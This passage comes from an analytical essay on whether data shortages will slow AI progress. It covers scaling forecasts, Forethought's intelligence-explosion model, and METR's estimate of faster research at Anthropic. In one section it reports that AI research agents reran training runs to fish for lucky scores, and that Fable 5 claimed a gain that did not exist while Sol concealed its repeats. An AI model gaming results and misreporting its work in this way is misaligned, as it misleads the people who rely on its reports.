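
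Several developments would prevent the slowdown. AI companies could earn a share of the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year, instead of the roughly $100 billion a year that a mildly useful product might support. Reinforcement learning could produce abilities well beyond mathematics and programming. Or researchers could find a way to learn from much less data. The forecaster thinks this is possible but sees no reason to expect it by any particular date. The proofs of 2026 have made reinforcement learning look more promising than it did when the forecast was made, at least where a computer can check the answer.

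The same forecaster's 2026 estimates describe a gentler slowdown. The largest pre-training run grows from 1.3 × 10^27 operations in 2026 to 2 × 10^28 in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031, which is 3.9-fold a year until 2028 and 2.2-fold a year afterwards. The shortage of text grows from 4.5-fold in 2028 to 15-fold in 2031. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, making up for a 15-fold shortage through repetition alone would take about 42 passes over the text. In the forecast, labs instead make the model about four times larger than the ideal and train it on the text about four times.

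Data-efficient training would let labs use more computation before text runs short again. The ideal amount of text grows with the square root of computation, so a method with a data-efficiency multiplier of *m* would allow roughly *m*² times as much computation. The table applies this estimate to three multipliers from earlier experiments.

| Multiplier | Extra computation it supports | Delay if computation grows 3.9-fold a year | Delay at 2.2-fold a year |
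|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 (five-model ensemble) | 14 times | 1.9 years | 3.4 years |
| 5 (roughly the estimated limit for ensembles) | 25 times | 2.4 years | 4.1 years |
| 12.9 (q0) | 166 times | 3.8 years | 6.5 years |

These estimates of the delay are generous, because they assume that multipliers measured on 100 or 200 million tokens would hold for 200 trillion, and they ignore the computation that the methods use. Even so, the gains would postpone the shortage by years rather than decades.

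Labs have also reduced the amount of pre-training they need. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the reasoning techniques introduced in 2024 let a model match earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, spending $2 million on the new post-training and $20 million on pre-training works as well as spending $2 million on the old post-training and $200 million on pre-training. This let OpenAI improve on GPT-4.5 with less training compute. But much of the saving depended on post-training starting at about 1% of the total. At the growth rate Epoch AI cites, tenfold every four months, post-training would have caught up with pre-training in eight months, and scaling it further would then be as expensive as scaling pre-training. Epoch AI also warned that a lack of good reinforcement-learning environments might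 limit further scaling.

### Would a shortage of data stop an intelligence explosion?

Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without much more hardware. Forethought asked whether data shortages would prevent it, and considered three phases.

In the first phase, labs keep scaling until AI matches people at AI research. Forethought thinks a lack of data could significantly delay this. Code is plentiful, but there are few records of how good researchers decide what to try, so labs may have to record researchers' screens as they work.

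The explosion itself starts at about the point where a lab's AI systems alone would make as much progress as its human researchers alone. Forethought estimates that the two together might then do ten times as much research as people alone, because people and AI have different strengths. Very roughly, this would triple the pace of software progress and double the overall pace of AI progress.

Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much during the explosion. Researchers can use the same data in every experiment, and with hardware almost fixed, labs couldn't train on vastly more data anyway. Quality is a bigger problem because of what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling. So far, labs have improved their data by filtering out poor text, paying experts for demonstrations and turning real software into practice tasks. These methods all rely on existing skill. An AI that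 is better than the experts needs better data than they can provide, so it has to create that data itself, for example by thinking about a problem for a long time and training on the result. This is possible, but slower and more expensive.

New techniques have another drawback, which Forethought calls the paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs, not just from the original paper. If an AI invents a replacement, none of that material will exist for it, so the next model might be worse at using the new technique than at using the Transformer. The lab could generate many explanations and examples, but that takes time and computation.

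Forethought expects both problems to slow the explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose the first large improvement in AI takes *T* months, and each later one takes *q* times as long as the one before. If *q* is below 1, then even an endless series of improvements takes only

T/(1 − q)

months. With a first step of four months and a second of one month, *q* is a quarter and the total is 5.3 months. If data problems make every step 50% longer, the steps take 6 months, then 1.5, and so on, for a total of 8 months. Each step is still a quarter as long as the last. Forethought would be surprised if the problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

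In the last phase, AI learns jobs across the economy, and the relevant comparison becomes how much data people need to learn them. If AI could learn from as little data as people do, it could learn each occupation from a thousand workers who wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, which would provide more than 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

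The main obstacle might then be getting companies' permission to use their data. Forethought imagines three companies that each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company can capture $4 of that because its data is now scarce. Each company therefore earns more by holding out while the other two sell, so the deal may fail. Forethought expects labs to get round this by offering each company a private model that no competitor can use, although a lab would learn more slowly that way than by pooling the data.

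### Three assumptions behind the conclusion

The argument for continued acceleration depends on the handicap being about equal at every step. If the handicap grows by a factor *g* at each step, each step takes *gq* times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if *gq* is below 1. With *q* at a quarter, the handicap would have to quadruple at each step to stop the acceleration. But if each step would otherwise take 80% as long as the last, growth of 25% would be enough. The handicap might grow if each new generation of techniques has less in common with anything people have written about. It might also shrink if labs respond by developing better learning methods, as Forethought expects, because a lab with those methods would no longer face the paradigm tax.

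The conclusion also depends on how much of past software progress could continue without better human data or more hardware. By a rough calculation from Patel and Han's results, each step would take about 49% longer if text improved half as fast above the human-quality ceiling while recipes improved as before. That is almost exactly the slowdown in Forethought's example. If text stopped improving altogether, each step would take about three times as long, which is more than Forethought expects. That extreme is unlikely, because reinforcement learning can already produce better solutions than people would write. Patel and Han also cite Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could do well at choosing training text, because they can train small models on different selections and compare the results.

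Hardware may be a more serious limit. Models of an intelligence explosion often use a parameter *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. With fixed hardware, progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. Forethought accepts that some advances work better in larger training runs, and that progress might be half as fast if those runs stopped growing. This would halve *r*, so an estimate of 1.5, for example, would become 0.75 and the explosion would fade. Forethought classes this as a shortage of computing power and leaves it out of its conclusion about data. But Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a large part of past progress came from advances that work better in larger runs, so the distinction matters less for predicting whether the explosion will happen.

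The last phase depends on the boldest assumption, that AI will invent a learner at least as data-efficient as a person. Forethought suggests four routes. AI could find a better algorithm for training from scratch, learn on the job by accumulating internal "thoughts" instead of words in its prompt, practise on synthetic data and simulations, or search for a different approach. The human brain shows that such learning is possible, but not how hard it would be to invent. Forethought is unsure that training from scratch will work and relies on at least one of the other routes.

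A commenter on Forethought's essay suggested that AI may need human-like data efficiency before an intelligence explosion can begin. Good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, and an AI that needs thousands of examples to update its judgement would always be behind. Forethought would answer that AI can compensate by working quickly, running many copies and testing constantly until it finds a more data-efficient way to learn. That argument works only if data-inefficient AI is good enough at research to make this discovery.

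### Can AI invent a better way to learn?

Owen and Bye ran a small test of this, in which models tried to match a training technique that human researchers had recently published. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The test is especially relevant because the technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, is a kind of self-distillation that Forethought lists among the promising routes to data efficiency.

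Sol's technique appeared to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although it reported one in its write-up. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own.

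Newer models did better but did not fully succeed. The paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the published result when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. These models therefore had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

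A lab could make up for a low success rate by trying many times. If one attempt in a hundred produced something as good as the human method, 500 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 500 attempts would cost $3 million, which a frontier lab could easily afford. People or other models would have to pick out the real successes, and the misleading write-ups make that harder. Repeated attempts are also much more expensive for methods that need testing in large training runs, such as data-efficient pre-training.

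Other evidence suggests that newer models are better at this kind of work. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, got most of their speedup by cutting the training schedule from 10.5 passes to between 9 and 9.75. Fable went further and introduced new ideas. However, the contest has a quick and clear score, and it rewards saving computation rather than data.

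### Faster progress at Anthropic

The strongest evidence for forecasts of faster AI progress comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the previous pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR based the estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

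The result depends on how METR analyses the tests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that the current acceleration isn't caused by faster growth in training computation, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. Outsiders can't check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The tests are also mainly tasks with clear answers, so the study provides little evidence about progress on unfamiliar, open-ended work.

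Two other studies give mixed evidence on whether AI is speeding up research. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a training program faster with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took 4.4 hours to do as well as the others did in eight. But *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at seven public records of better algorithms, including two for training small networks quickly, and found no clear acceleration by August, although AI had contributed to both of the network-training records. Progress inside labs could be much faster than progress in public, or faster work on individual tasks might not yet have led to many more important discoveries.

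The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts sharply because of METR's study. It forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

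They calculate from METR's figures that AI is now progressing 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Even their most aggressive earlier model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then used several methods to forecast the arrival of the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 |
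| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of higher productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods are not independent, because several use evidence from the same company. The simple extrapolations also have no separate input for data, so they would miss a shortage that hadn't yet slowed the trend. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. The group's record also suggests some caution. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.

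Even so, METR's estimate matters for the argument about data, because Anthropic seems to be close to a twofold speed-up with models that learn very inefficiently. Forethought's rough figure for the overall speed-up at the start of an intelligence explosion was also about two. Either the explosion is nearer than most people thought, or the pace of progress can double well before AI can do research alone. Owen and Bye's results favour the second explanation. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a lack of computing power or of data from real-world experiments could still hold progress back even if agents gained better judgement.

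### If data efficiency and generalisation improve separately

If data efficiency improves but generalisation doesn't, pre-training can keep growing for a few more years on roughly the existing stock of text. Labs might also need fewer expert examples for each skill, which would lower the cost of training models for less common jobs. But they would still have to identify and collect data for each new kind of work. AI research could speed up a great deal where experiments have clear scores, but models would improve more slowly at choosing research directions. The 2027 forecasts could still be right about much of AI research. Forethought predicts that most work in competitive industries would be automated within a year of an explosion, but it would probably take longer, because models would remain unreliable in situations their training didn't cover.

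The fastest forecasts become much more plausible if both data efficiency and generalisation improve. A model could learn a job from a few months of recordings and handle most exceptions without new training, so the pace of automation would depend mainly on access to workplaces, the supply of chips, and law. The paradigm tax on AI systems doing research would also be small, because they could master a new technique from a short description. Physical work might still be automated more slowly, because robots take time to build.

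If neither data efficiency nor generalisation improves, progress slows most in the areas where labs have relied on more text. By 2031, the largest models would have only a fifteenth of the ideal amount of text, and each new field would need its own purchased data or practice environments. Progress wouldn't immediately return to the pace of earlier years, because the acceleration that METR measured happened without human-like data efficiency, and reinforcement learning could continue to improve mathematics, programming and the parts of AI research that a computer can check. A superhuman AI researcher might arrive later than 2027, or be superhuman only at certain kinds of research, and progress in the rest of the economy would have to wait until someone collected the data.
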